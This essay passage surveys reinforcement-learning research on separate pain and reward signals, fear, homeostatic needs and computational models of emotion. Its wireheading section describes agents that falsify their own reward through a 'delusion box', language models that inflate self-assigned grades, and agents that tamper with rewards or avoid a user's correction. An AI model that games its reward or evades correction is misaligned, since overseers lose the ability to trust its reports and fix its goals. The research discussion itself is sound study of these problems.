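Freeway gives points only for crossing, so the ordinary agent received no punishment when a car hit the chicken. The fearful agent had extra information, because the researchers had labelled every lost life as a catastrophe. The Freeway result therefore doesn't show that fear has to be a separate signal. The toy tasks are better evidence, because there Lipton and colleagues also tried training the ordinary agent more often on its catastrophes, and it did no better.

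The fear enters the learning target with a fixed weight, so the main network still learns from one reward, r − λF. The separate danger network helps because it has its own memory, which ordinary training doesn't erase. The fear can therefore persist after the danger is gone, just as Solomon's dogs kept jumping long after the last shock.

### Learning the worst that could happen

Q-learning values a state by its best action. If an agent next to a hotplate can take either a safe action or a painful one, the state's value depends only on the safe action and doesn't reflect the risk of pain. This is fine for an agent that always picks the best action, but an agent that is still exploring sometimes acts at random and may touch the hotplate.

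*Parallel Reward and Punishment Control in Humans and Robots* (Elfwing and Seymour, 2017) presents an algorithm called MaxPain. It learns to predict reward in the usual way, from the best action available next. In parallel, it learns to predict pain from the worst action available next, so the pain forecast describes what would happen to an agent that was trying to hurt itself. MaxPain weighs the two forecasts against each other when it chooses an action.

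The table shows the pain forecasts along a corridor that ends in a hotplate. A burn is −10 and γ is 0.9.

| Steps from the hotplate | Q-learning: towards it | Q-learning: away from it | MaxPain: towards it | MaxPain: away from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | 0 | −10 | −8.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −9 | −7.3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | −8.1 | −6.6 |

With Q-learning, only the last step has a bad value. With MaxPain, every step towards the hotplate is worse than a step away, so the agent keeps its distance. This caution can also make it pass up safe rewards. If a meal lies on the last square before the hotplate, the agent could eat it and walk away unharmed. But an agent that adds the two forecasts with equal weights fetches the meal only if it is worth more than 9, while a single-signal agent would fetch any meal.

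Elfwing and Seymour tested MaxPain in a grid world and in a version of the mountain car task, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. They report much safer behaviour early in learning. But *A Story of Two Streams* (2019) compared MaxPain with a new method that also splits reward into a positive and a negative stream, and found that MaxPain performed poorly at playing a game.

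*Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy* (2024) later replaced the strict best and worst cases with smoother averages. It also gave the two parts separate memories, because an agent that is good at avoiding pain collects few examples of it. In *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Uchibe (2026) let the two parts influence each other during learning. The reward part is steered toward actions that the pain part rates as safe, and the pain part learns mainly about actions that the reward part is likely to take, rather than every way the agent could harm itself.

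Wang and Uchibe compared four agents on a simulated wheeled robot that had to find a coloured cylinder in three mazes. The robot received a reward of 5 for reaching the cylinder and a penalty of 0.5 for each collision. They averaged the results over five runs.

| Agent | Signals | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-network | One reward | Longest routes and most collisions |
| Soft Q-learning | One reward, with averaged values | Far fewer collisions, but long routes |
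| The 2024 method | Reward and pain, learned independently | Collisions fell fastest early on, but varied more in the hardest maze |
| The 2026 method | Reward and pain, linked during learning | Slightly slower at first, then steadier, with routes of competitive length |

All four agents learned to reach the goal. Soft Q-learning removed many of the collisions with only one reward, which means a separate pain signal isn't needed for much of the safety. Both agents with two signals also had separate memories. In Wang and Uchibe's grid worlds, separate memories alone made learning faster and more stable than a shared one, so some of the advantage may come from how the agents stored their experience. Wang and Uchibe also tuned the 2026 method for this study, while the other agents used the best settings from earlier work.

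In MaxPain and its successors, pain is bad by definition. *Online Reward-Punishment Learning from Fixed-Channel Perceptual Event Streams without Environment Rewards* (2026) makes pain a perception instead, and the agent learns from later consequences whether to count it as good or bad. A medicine that changes pain by the same amount in two situations gets a positive value where it helps and a negative one where it harms. An anaesthetic gets a negative value even though it reduces pain.

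### One learner for each need

An animal that is both hungry and thirsty has to decide which need to meet first. In Keramati and Gutkin's theory, a single reward covers all its needs. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compares an agent that learns from a single reward with one that has a separate learner for each need.

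The agents lived on a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different corner, and could see only the squares around them. Their four internal levels started at 0.5, fell slightly with every step and had a target of 5. The single agent had one large network. The modular agent had four smaller networks with the same total number of adjustable parameters, and it took the action with the highest value summed across the four. Each agent learned over one life of 30,000 steps.

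Learning agents normally need to try random actions at first. The single agent did better with a longer period of random exploration, up to 10,000 steps. The modular agent matched or beat the best single agents with almost no random actions. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that this is because each learner's choices help the others explore. When the hunger learner is in control, it takes the agent to places the thirst learner would never have chosen, and the thirst learner learns about them too.

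Halfway through some runs, the researchers fixed one of the internal levels at 20, a value neither agent had encountered. The modular agent kept its other three levels steady, but the single agent lost control of its other three and did not clearly recover. A fuller study, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds* (2023), again found that modular agents explored without outside prompting and coped with change. They also kept their levels stable as the number of needs grew.

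However, the two agents in the 2022 experiment did not have equivalent rewards. If d₁ to d₄ are the distances from the four targets, the single agent's reward was the fall in

√(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴)

while each learner in the modular agent was rewarded for the fall in its own d². These formulas give very different results once one level is fixed at 20, which is 15 away from its target. For making up a shortage of 1 in another level, the modular agent's learner still receives a reward of 1. The single agent receives √50,626 − √50,625, or about 0.002. It had almost nothing left to learn from, which could explain much of its failure. A fairer comparison would give the single agent the sum of the four separate rewards.

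The learners also used Q-learning, so each one computed its values as if it alone controlled the agent. This caused no obvious problem here because the discount factor was only 0.5, so future rewards that a learner wrongly predicted had little effect on its values.

An agent can also adapt to its needs without separate learners. In *Neural Networks with Motivation*, Shuvaev, Tran and colleagues (2019) gave a single network the agent's position and the current strength of each need as inputs. The agent moved through a grid of four rooms, each with a different resource. When it entered a room, it earned a reward equal to its current need for that room's resource, and that need reset to zero. Needs then grew by 1 per step, up to a maximum.

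An agent that stays in one room earns an average of 0.5 per step, because the need grows to 1 and returns to zero every other step. Going back and forth between two rooms earns 1 per step. If needs can grow large enough, the best strategy is to tour all four rooms, spending three steps in each, which earns 9 + 0 + 1 = 10 per room, or about 3.3 per step.

Shuvaev and colleagues trained 41 networks with different limits on how far the needs could grow. The networks generally found the best strategy for their limit. When the researchers removed the needs from the input, only one of the 41 learned to tour the rooms, although touring was best in three quarters of the cases. An agent could tour the rooms by position alone, so the needs seem to have helped mainly because the network could use them to work out why the same room gave a reward of 9 on one visit and 1 on another. In a second task, the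 needs marked which cities on a map the agent still had to visit, and the network found the shortest route in 82% of tests.

### A robot with needs and pleasures

Berto, Costa and colleagues (2023) set out to test Berridge's distinction between "wanting" and "liking" in a simulated robot, in *Learning Goal-based Movement via Motivational-based Models in Cognitive Mobile Robots*. The robot moved around a grid with four charging stations. Its battery held 50 units, and its target charge was 30. One version received reward only for keeping its battery near the target, which they call "wanting". The other also received a fixed amount of pleasure at each station, from 1 at station D to 4 at station C, which they call "liking". They trained each version with slow, medium and fast battery drain, and with stations that charged at the same speed or at different speeds.

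Pleasure had little effect on robots that drained quickly. When all stations charged equally, these robots went to the nearest one because they could run out of energy on a longer trip. Pleasure changed the behavior of slow-draining robots the most. With identical stations, the robot without pleasure waited near a station and charged when it needed to, while the robot with pleasure spent most of its time inside station C. When the stations charged at different speeds, the slow-draining robot with pleasure preferred station A, which charged gently and was fairly pleasant, and it stayed closer to its target than the robot without pleasure.

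Berto and colleagues conclude that the slow robot at station C preferred pleasure to a balanced battery, but it may simply have learned badly. A full battery is 20 units above the target, and the penalty is half the excess, so a robot sitting at station C with a full battery receives −10 + 4 = −6 per step, while a robot near its target receives 1. The slow robot's average reward also fell during training.

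The experiment also doesn't compare one signal with two, because the robot adds pleasure to the battery reward and learns a single value estimate from the total. Neither part is craving in Berridge's sense, because the battery reward depends on the robot's present state and not on how strongly a cue attracts it. A test of craving would need something like Zhang and colleagues' κ, which would change how strongly a charging station attracts the robot before the robot had learned anything new about the station.

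### Is one number enough?

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that maximizing reward is enough to produce the abilities associated with intelligence. A squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger, for example, has to recognise nuts, handle them and remember where it buried them. They argued that a single number can represent a weighted mix of goals, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk.

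Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022). They pointed out that some preferences can't be expressed as a weighted sum, and that an agent that keeps a separate value for each goal can adapt faster when priorities change. They also expected such agents to be safer and better able to explain their choices.

The objection about weighted sums doesn't rule out a single reward. The agent that judges a plan by its scarcer resource can't use a weighted sum of food and water, but its designer could still give it one reward at the end, of 0 for each lopsided plan and 4 for the balanced one. If the food and water arrive bit by bit, the agent must also keep track of how much of each it has, because that determines what the next drink is worth. Keramati and Gutkin's reward already combines several needs into one number with a non-linear formula.

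In Singh's own experiments with Lewis and Barto, simulated animals had one measure of fitness, but they scored higher on it when their reward included a penalty for thirst. If evolution likewise maximized one quantity, it could still have produced animals with several signals, because those animals learned faster or made fewer fatal mistakes. *Reward is enough* would then describe what evolution selected for, but not how many signals an animal's brain should use.

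Changing priorities are a stronger argument for separate values. An agent that has stored only a total can't work out afterwards how much of it came from water. Shuvaev and colleagues' network avoids this problem by taking its needs as an input, but it learned what to do by experiencing those needs during training. Robinson and Berridge's rats approached the salt lever the first time they were short of salt. A network trained without any salt shortage would have had no examples of this to learn from. An agent with a separate estimate for salt could approach the lever the first time it ran short, provided that an innate mechanism changed the weight given to salt.

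## Whether an agent cares about the outcome or about its own signal

The boy who is afraid of the hotplate could avoid pain by keeping his hand off it, or by numbing his hand and touching it whenever he liked. Numbing his hand is just as good if he cares only about the pain, but much worse if he cares about his hand, because he could burn himself badly without noticing. Similarly, an agent with one signal or several might pursue either the signals or the things they are about.

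### Ten hours of pain or a painless lobotomy

In a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, one commenter used a thought experiment to argue that fear and pain differ in this respect. You must choose between ten hours of intense but harmless pain and a painless lobotomy, an operation that cuts connections in the front of the brain and can leave a person dull and apathetic. The commenter added that we would willingly take a painkiller, but not a drug that removed our fear of the lobotomy. The argument runs as follows:

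1. Most people would accept the pain to avoid the lobotomy.
2. People take drugs that remove pain, but they would refuse a drug that removed their fear of a lobotomy.
3. An agent with a utility function scores predicted futures by what it cares about now. It has a reason to keep that function, because without it the agent would stop avoiding the futures it now scores low.
4. Fear fits this description, since it depends on a predicted future and people want to keep it. Pain depends only on the present, and people are glad to lose it.
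5. Fear therefore behaves like the output of a utility function, and pain behaves like a training signal, which serves to change later behaviour.

The first premise adds little. Suppose each hour of pain subtracts 100 units and each waking hour of ordinary life gives a woman 1 unit of enjoyment. Ten hours of pain would subtract 1,000 units, while a lobotomy that halved her enjoyment for 30 years would subtract about 88,000, so she should choose the pain even if she cares only about her own pleasure and pain. The choice also depends on the amounts, since another participant would rather lose a finger than go through enough torture. A lobotomy that left the woman perfectly content would be a better test, because then only her present concerns would give her a reason to refuse it.

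The second premise compares a pain that is harmless by definition with a justified fear. People treat pain and fear more alike when both signals are useful, or when neither is.

| | The signal can still protect her | The signal can no longer protect her |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | She refuses to numb a broken ankle and walk on it | She takes a painkiller once the ankle is in plaster |
| Fear | She refuses a drug that would make her agree to a lobotomy | She takes a sedative before an operation she has decided to have |

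Many people do take drugs for anxiety. The commenter allowed for exceptions among people whose fear is mistaken, such as a man who is terrified of flying although he knows planes are safe. A drug brings his fear closer to his own judgement of the risk. But a woman waiting for risky heart surgery may also want a sedative, and her fear is justified. She has already weighed the risk, and being afraid won't make the operation safer.

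If fear were simply her utility function, she would gain nothing from the sedative, because the drug doesn't change what will happen to her. She gains because fear is also unpleasant. She wants to keep the forecast of harm and the push to avoid it while they are useful, but she would like to be rid of the dread. The argument therefore applies to at most part of fear. Even that part can be wrong by the person's own standards, as it is for the man on the plane, so his standards must come from something other than that part of his fear.

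### Does fear need a separate concept?

Another participant replied that current utility is roughly how much pleasure or pain a person feels now, and that future utility is just an extrapolation of it, so a separate concept of future utility is redundant. This restates the single-reward theory, in which pain is the reward and fear is the forecast of pain. The theory explains most everyday fears.

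The contented lobotomy patient is harder for this theory to explain. Suppose she would feel 2 units of pleasure an hour after the operation, but only 1 without it. If she chose by extrapolating her pleasure, she would have the operation. If she refuses, she seems to be applying her present concerns to a future in which she would no longer have them. A defender of the single-reward theory could answer that she has learned to fear brain damage because it usually makes life worse, and that she can't really imagine being content afterwards. Both accounts predict a refusal, so asking people what they would choose won't show which is right.

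The same participant explained why expected pain should feel different from actual pain. Expected pain may never come, and mixing the two would make it harder to tell which action caused the signal. Suppose the boy expects 8 units of pain as he enters the kitchen and 9 as he reaches the stove, and then receives 10 when he touches the hotplate. If the expectations counted as pain, he would receive 27 units for a 10-unit burn, and 17 of them would punish harmless steps. This is a good reason to keep forecasts out of the outcome signal, but an agent that learns from a single reward through prediction errors already does so.

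### Changing beliefs instead of the world

An agent penalized for fear can reduce the penalty without becoming safer. Suppose a robot's fear penalty is 10 times its estimate of the probability that a hotplate is on. At an estimate of 50%, the penalty is 5. Turning the hotplate off would bring the fear penalty down to 0 but add a penalty of 2 for effort. If the robot could convince itself that the hotplate was already off, the fear penalty would also fall to 0, with no effort, but the robot might then burn itself.

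An agent rewarded for pleasant expectations gains by raising its expectations, just as one rewarded for its prediction errors gains by lowering them. Lipton and colleagues' fearful agents had no action that could edit their danger network, but a more capable agent might find one.

If the robot's fear is proportional to the probability of pain, refusing to check whether the hotplate is on doesn't lower its fear on average, because good and bad answers balance out, as they do with early news of a prize. To lower its average fear, the robot must believe something the evidence doesn't support, or its fear must be out of proportion to the probability.

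People at risk of Huntington's disease seem to do something like this. The disease is fatal, and the child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting it. A genetic test can show whether they have inherited it. Emily Oster, Ira Shoulson and Ray Dorsey reported in 2013 that few people at risk took the test before they had symptoms, although it cost them little. Those who had not taken it were optimistic about their health and made decisions, such as when to retire, as if they did not have the disease. People who knew they had it made quite different decisions.

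Suppose a woman has a 50% chance of having a disease, and her dread is proportional to the probability she believes, reaching 20 units if she knows she has it. If she believes the chance is 50%, she has 10 units of dread. A test would leave her with either 20 or 0, which also averages 10. But if she can persuade herself that the chance is only 10%, she has 2 units, and the test would raise her dread by 8 units on average.

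She might also avoid the test because she finds uncertainty easier to bear than you would expect from the probabilities, a preference that Caplin and Leahy's theory allows. That would explain why she refuses the test, but not why she plans her retirement as if she were healthy, which suggests that her beliefs have changed too.

### Why bad news is hard to accept

The researcher Steven Byrnes has suggested how a person could come to hold a comforting belief without choosing to. When a person starts to believe that a future reward will be much smaller than expected, their value estimate drops, which produces a large negative prediction error. The error comes just as the person accepts the news, so it may punish accepting it.

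Suppose a man expects a job worth 10 and gets a letter offering one worth 4. With no discounting, believing the letter gives a prediction error of 4 − 10 = −6, while finding a reason to doubt it gives an error of 0. If the brain trains thoughts the way it trains actions, he will learn to look for such reasons. The error still comes when he starts the job, but by then the doubting is long past, and his brain may not attribute the error to it.

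The mechanism should be weaker for familiar bad news. If letters with bad news usually came in thin envelopes, the prediction error would move to the sight of the envelope, as it moved to the bell for Pavlov's dog, and reading the letter would bring no further punishment. Byrnes offered the idea tentatively, and it still needs to be tested in an experiment that separates thoughts from the outcomes they predict.

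Byrnes was responding to an account of craving by Kaj Sotala, who draws on Buddhist psychology. Sotala uses "craving" to mean a drive to obtain pleasant feelings and get rid of unpleasant ones, which is different from Berridge's "wanting". Such a craving is about the feeling, even though it seems to be about an outcome. The person believes they need the outcome to be happy, and tends to notice only evidence that supports this belief. Sotala thinks people also have motives that don't involve craving, and can pursue the same goals through them.

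Byrnes doubted that craving and ordinary motivation are two systems. Someone deciding whether to go to the dentist weighs the unpleasant thought of the visit against the attractive thought of healthy teeth, which suggests that both are the same kind of thing. On this view, a craving is an ordinary motive that has become too strong for clear thinking. Sotala agreed this was possible, although the two feel different in kind. If Byrnes is right, wishful thinking is a risk for any agent that learns from prediction errors and has some control over its beliefs, even one with no separate reward for anticipation.

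### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied a simpler way for an agent to deceive itself. Their *delusion box* is any mechanism that lets an agent change its observations before they reach it. The agent writes the program that the box applies to them. Ring and Orseau asked what four kinds of ideal agent would do with the box.

| What the agent maximises | What it does with the box |
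|---|---|
| Reward | Sets its reward to the maximum at every step |
| Success at a goal defined by its observations | Shows itself the observations that count as success |
| Correct predictions | Replaces the world with something easy to predict |
| Knowledge of its environment | Avoids constant use, because the box hides the things it could learn |

For the first agent, suppose the maximum reward is 1 and the average without the box is r̄. The agent gives a probability P to the box being real. Using the box is then worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most Pr̄ + (1 − P), even if the agent would get the full reward in a world without a box. Using it is better if

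P > 1/(2 − r̄)

If honest work earns 0.5, the agent will use the box once it is more than two thirds sure that the box exists. If honest work earns 0.9, it needs to be about 91% sure.

Ring and Orseau compare a reward-maximising agent that falsifies its own reward to a human drug addict. The agent is better off in one way, because it only has to falsify its reward and can see the rest of the world and reason about it. It can still be harmful. Ring and Orseau argue that if the environment can rewrite the agent's code, the agent may behave exactly like one whose only aim is to survive, because it already has the maximum reward and only has to protect the code that collects it.

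These agents choose actions by predicting their future reward, but not every agent trained on reward does this. Some alignment researchers object that training strengthens whatever behaviour led to reward in the past. An agent that earned reward by collecting diamonds may come to care about diamonds, and then it has no reason to enter the box even if it learns about it. Others reply that training can't rule out an agent that cares about the reward itself, because it will do at least as well on every reward it receives, and the two agents behave alike until they find a box.

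Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two small language models in a setup close to a delusion box. The models classified film reviews, did simple arithmetic and summarised news articles over 500 rounds of training. In one condition, a model graded its own answer and received the grade as its reward. In another, it graded its answer, but its reward depended on the answer's true quality. In a third, it did not grade its answer.

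The models that set their own reward gave themselves much higher grades than their accuracy justified. On summaries, one model's reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy, measured by overlap with a reference summary, was about 0.05. Without self-grading, its accuracy was about 0.20. For film reviews, the gap between grade and accuracy was smaller, about 0.20, perhaps because the right answer is clearer. The gap for summaries was still about 0.55 when the grades had no effect on reward, which suggests that much of the inflation was simply overconfidence.

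Unsurprisingly, the models failed to learn to summarise, since a good summary earned them no reward. They also didn't need to plan to discover the trick, because every answer came with a grade and training reinforced those with high grades. The experiment shows that an agent can learn to inflate its own signal if training rewards it for doing so, but not that an agent trained on an accurate signal would look for a way to corrupt it.

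### Scoring the future with present concerns

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed agents that use a utility function to score the futures they predict, instead of predicting how much reward they will receive. Suppose a robot has to feed a dog. It expects to feed it imperfectly and earn a reward of 8, while a delusion box would show it a perfectly fed dog and give it a reward of 10. A robot that maximises predicted reward chooses the box. A robot that scores predicted futures predicts that using the box would leave it deluded and the dog hungry, gives that future 0, and feeds the dog.

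Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, reached a similar design by thinking about his own dogs. He couldn't see them, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen and judged from this that they were reasonably happy. He wanted them to be well, so he had a reason to avoid anything that would mislead him about them. His agent first learns a model of the world from its actions and observations, then calculates utility from the model. The designer has to describe things such as dogs or people in advance, and the agent fails if nothing in its model matches the description. Hibbard supported the design with two examples but did not prove that it works for agents in general.

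An agent might also change its utility function. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface. It can type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose the program currently wins half its games and would lose them all if it stopped trying.

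| How the program judges the change | Score if it keeps its function | Score if it replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| By the function it will have afterwards | 0.5 | 1 |
| By its present function, without foreseeing that it will play differently | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| By its present function, foreseeing that it will play differently | 0.5 | 0 |

The first program types the command, the second is indifferent and might type it by accident, and only the third has a reason not to. Everitt and colleagues conclude that an agent's ability to modify itself is harmless only if the agent foresees the effects and judges them by its current utility function. A person who refuses to have her fear of a lobotomy removed is reasoning like the third program.

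Most people say they would also refuse a life of pure pleasure. *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which scientists offer to connect your brain to a machine that gives you the greatest possible pleasure for a very long life. They would then send you into deep space, where nobody could interfere. People's refusal fits the idea that they score the future by their present concerns. One reader of the article objected that people are poor at predicting what they would do, and pointed to the hold that computer games have on players. Another noted that the machine gives only enjoyment, and might attract more people if it also satisfied their cravings.

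### What the remedy leaves unsolved

An agent that protects its utility function will protect it even if it is mistaken. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with an agent on a small grid of rocks and diamonds. Its designers want diamonds, but its reward function mistakenly rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. If the agent passes a certain square, the user corrects the mistake. On other squares, the agent can change the rewards itself.

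| Agent | What it does |
|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward it will receive | Makes both rocks and diamonds pay, then collects both |
| Scores the future by its present reward function and foresees the correction | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Scores the future by its present reward function and plans as if the function will never change | Neither avoids the user nor changes the rewards, and ends up collecting diamonds |
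| Tries to learn what the user wants | Goes straight to the user, then collects diamonds |

The second agent resembles a man so afraid of lifts that he refuses therapy because it would make him willing to use one. The third accepts correction, but only because it plans for a future that may not happen. The fourth depends on assumptions about how the user's instructions relate to what the user wants, and it might press the user too hard for information. Even an agent that values its present goals may sometimes want to change them, for example by adopting more cooperative goals to persuade others to work with it.

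An agent that is still learning its goals can't judge its plans by its present goals alone. *Value learners & wireheading* describes a drone that must deliver a sandwich but doesn't know whether the customer is at home or at work. Suppose a correct delivery adds 10 to its score and finding out where the customer is subtracts 1. If the drone's present goals give equal weight to both places, flying to either one scores 5, and finding out first scores only 4. If the drone instead scores its plans by the goals it will have once it knows, finding out first scores 9. The designer must therefore decide which changes of goal count as learning. This is especially hard when the goals come from human approval, because an agent could make people easier to please instead of serving them better.

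An agent can also earn reward by falsifying its inputs. In another version of the grid, the agent can stick pictures of diamonds over its camera and earn reward for seeing them. Protecting the reward function doesn't help, because the function works correctly on false information. Everitt and colleagues discuss Hibbard's solution, which bases reward on what the agent believes instead of what it sees. An agent that knows it has covered its camera won't believe that it has more diamonds. But the reward function must interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, and those beliefs must be accurate enough to be useful. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* accepts that the beliefs must be accurate, but argues that an agent with a bad model has more immediate problems, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

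None of these designs stops an agent from deceiving itself if its utility function includes its own feelings. Suppose that taking the test would let the woman at risk of Huntington's disease make better plans, worth 3 units to her, but would take away the 8 units of comfort she gets from her optimism. She takes the test if her utility function counts only the plans, but refuses if it also counts the comfort, even though she foresees the effects correctly and judges them by what she cares about now. A designer could prevent this by leaving anticipatory feelings out of the utility function, but the agent would then see no value in having something to look forward to.

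## Which quantities in a learning agent correspond to feelings

A designer who wanted to leave anticipatory feelings out of an agent would have to know which of its quantities correspond to feelings, if any do. The main candidates are the reward, the value estimate and the prediction error. Another is the difference between what the agent got and what a different action would have brought, if the agent finds that out. Researchers have matched each of these quantities to human feelings. In most of this work, they test only whether a quantity rises and falls as a feeling does, and leave aside whether the agent is conscious of anything.

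### Formulas for joy, fear and happiness

Jacobs, Broekens and Jonker (2014), in *Joy, Distress, Hope, and Fear in Reinforcement Learning*, based joy and distress on the prediction error, and hope and fear on the value estimate:

joy or distress = [r + V(s′) − V(s)] × (1 − P)

hope or fear = V(s)

Positive results are joy or hope, and negative ones are distress or fear. An error of the same size produces more joy when P, the probability that the agent's action leads to the state s′, is low.

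They tested these labels on simulated agents that collected rewards in a maze. Joy and distress appeared before hope and fear, much as babies show joy at about three months and fear at seven or eight months. Joy faded when the same reward kept coming, and fear faded when the bad event stopped. The order is weak evidence for the labels, because the agents' values changed only through prediction errors, so hope and fear could not have come first. The researchers also failed to confirm that lower expectations make joy more intense. They published a fuller version as *A reinforcement learning model of joy, distress, hope and fear* (2015).

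Broekens and Baarslag (2014), in *Optimistic Risk Perception in the Temporal Difference error*, explain that joy can't simply be the reward, because joy wears off with repetition even when the reward stays the same. They also point out a flaw in using the value estimate, V(s), for both hope and fear. Suppose someone has an 80% chance of a shock worth −10 and a 20% chance of a prize worth 40. V(s) is then −8 + 8 = 0, which would mean neither hope nor fear, although most people would feel both. Broekens and Baarslag therefore derive hope from the good paths ahead and fear from the bad ones, which gives 8 for hope and −8 for fear in this example.

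Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2016), in *Fear and Hope Emerge from Anticipation in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a forward model to find the particular event that the agent hopes for or fears. The agent simulates possible futures and gives each future state s′ the score

P(s′) × [R + γᵈV(s′) − V(s)]

P(s′) is the probability of reaching state s′, d is the number of steps it takes, and R is the discounted reward along the way. The part in brackets is the prediction error the agent would have if it reached s′. Hope is the highest positive score and fear is the lowest negative one. These definitions follow a psychological theory in which an emotion's strength is the probability of an event times its desirability.

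In one test, an agent drove a taxi that had to deliver a passenger, and 30% of deliveries failed. The agent made its first delivery after about 400 steps but showed no hope on later trips until a delivery failed, at around step 500. Before then, it had never seen a failure and predicted success with certainty. In another test, agents walked near a cliff. Those that sometimes moved at random were especially afraid at the edge, where a single random move could kill them. An agent that looked only two steps ahead sometimes failed to detect the cliff when it was three or four steps away.

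*A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Daswani and Leike, 2015) treats the reward as pleasure and the ordinary prediction error as happiness. It divides the error into payout, the reward minus the reward the agent expected at that step, and good news, the change in the agent's forecast of future reward. In the paper's example, an airline passenger gets a free drink just as the pilot announces that the engines have failed. The drink gives her pleasure, but the news is so bad that she is unhappy overall.

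Robb Rutledge and colleagues based their 2014 equation on people's own reports. In a phone app, 18,420 people made 30 choices each between a certain number of points and a gamble with two equally likely results. Every two or three choices, the app asked how happy they were at that moment. *Between Pleasure and Contentment* gives the equation, which in words is

happiness = w₀ + w₁ × certain rewards + w₂ × expected values + w₃ × prediction errors

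The certain rewards come from choosing the safe option, and the expected values are the average results of the gambles people chose. Each term sums past events, giving less weight to older ones. The baseline w₀ represents a person's usual mood, and *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms* uses it to study depression.

In an earlier experiment, the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ came out at 0.52, 0.35 and 0.8. A gamble with expected value e and result x therefore adds

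0.35e + 0.8(x − e) = 0.8x − 0.45e

A higher expectation makes people happier before the result, by 0.35 for each unit of expectation, but less happy with the same result afterwards, by 0.45 per unit.

### A shock that does not come

Suppose a volunteer presses one of two buttons. Half the time nothing happens. The other half, a light comes on, and 80% of the time the light is followed by a shock worth −10. With γ = 1, her value estimate is −4 before the light and −8 once it is on. The table shows what each proposal gives, leaving out her baseline mood and earlier trials.

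| Proposal | As the light comes on | If no shock comes | If the shock comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Value estimate: Jacobs and colleagues' hope or fear | −8 | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction error: Daswani and Leike's happiness | −4 | 8 | −2 |
| Error times surprise: Jacobs and colleagues' joy or distress | −2 | 6.4 | −0.4 |
| Simulated futures: Moerland and colleagues' hope and fear | 1.6 and −1.6 | 0 | 0 |
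| Rutledge's equation | −2.8 | 3.6 | −4.4 |
| Comparison, if the other button was safe | None yet | 0 | −10 |
| Comparison, if the other button would have given a shock | None yet | 10 | 0 |

Most people would feel relieved when no shock comes, but the reward is 0. The prediction error corresponds to this relief. The difference between this outcome and the other button's outcome corresponds to it only if the other button would have given a shock.

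When the shock comes, the prediction error is only −2 because she mostly expected it. If a shock always followed the light, the error would be 0, but the shock would still hurt. Daswani and Leike can accept this because they count pain as negative reward and unhappiness as negative error. Their definition and the reward theory are about different feelings, and both could be right.

Fear during the wait is harder to explain with the prediction error, which occurs only as the light comes on. The value estimate stays at −8 until the light goes off. Fear as Moerland and colleagues define it also lasts, but it depends on uncertainty. In this example hope and fear are equally strong, because the two possible errors balance when the forecast is accurate. If the shock were certain, both would be 0. Yet many of Story and colleagues' volunteers accepted extra shocks so that shocks they were certain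 to get would come sooner, which is hard to explain if only uncertain harm is frightening. The value estimate matches dread better, although people also make many forecasts without feeling anything about them.

Daswani and Leike also proved that an agent that knows its environment perfectly has an expected happiness of zero, because its good and bad surprises cancel out. They connect this with research on lottery winners, accident victims and others whose happiness tended to return to its earlier level after a major event. But the definition doesn't explain why some people are usually happier than others. It also implies that someone who has been in constant pain for years, and predicts each day's experience exactly, is neither happy nor unhappy.

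### Separating theories that overlap

Daswani and Leike tested their definition on Rutledge's data. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with people's ratings, compared with 0.60 for Rutledge's equation and 0.59 for a model that used only reward. They called the result inconclusive because the expected reward was close to zero, which made rewards and prediction errors nearly the same. Other evidence supports a role for prediction errors. According to *A link between age, affect, and predictions?*, a drug that raises dopamine strengthened the effect of these errors on happiness.

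People's happiness may depend less on the size of a reward than on whether they win. In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, a model based on the estimated chance of winning, and on errors in that estimate, explained 58% of the variation in happiness when the odds were stable and 62% when they changed. A matching model that instead used errors in the predicted amount of reward explained 47% and 51%. But a model based on wins and losses did about as well as the best model, so the data don't clearly show that happiness depended on what people had predicted.

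Parr, Madlon-Kay and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the relationship between affective valence and reinforcement learning*, developed a way to separate the theories by the pattern of effects each predicts. A $5 win is usually a large reward, better than expected and better than the result of the other option, so happiness after a win fits all three theories. If feelings follow the reward alone, expected reward should have no effect on feelings about the result. If feelings follow the prediction error, expected reward should have an effect equal and opposite to that of the reward.

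For example, suppose an extra dollar of reward raises people's ratings by 0.5 and an extra dollar of expected reward lowers them by 0.3. A prediction error can explain effects of 0.3 and −0.3, which leaves 0.2 for reward alone. The two effects total 0.8 in size. The prediction error accounts for 0.6 of that, or 75%, and reward alone accounts for the other 25%. Parr and colleagues did the same with seven effects and three theories.

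In the first two studies, people repeatedly chose between two abstract pictures, saw what each would have paid, and sometimes rated how good or bad they felt.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People who took part | 101 | 191 |
| People in the analysis | 79 | 120 |
| What they rated | How they felt at that moment | How the chosen picture or the result made them feel |
| Possible results | −$5 to +$5, with fixed odds | −$2 or +$2, with changing odds |
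| Share of reward | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| Share of prediction error | 0.50 | 0.04 |
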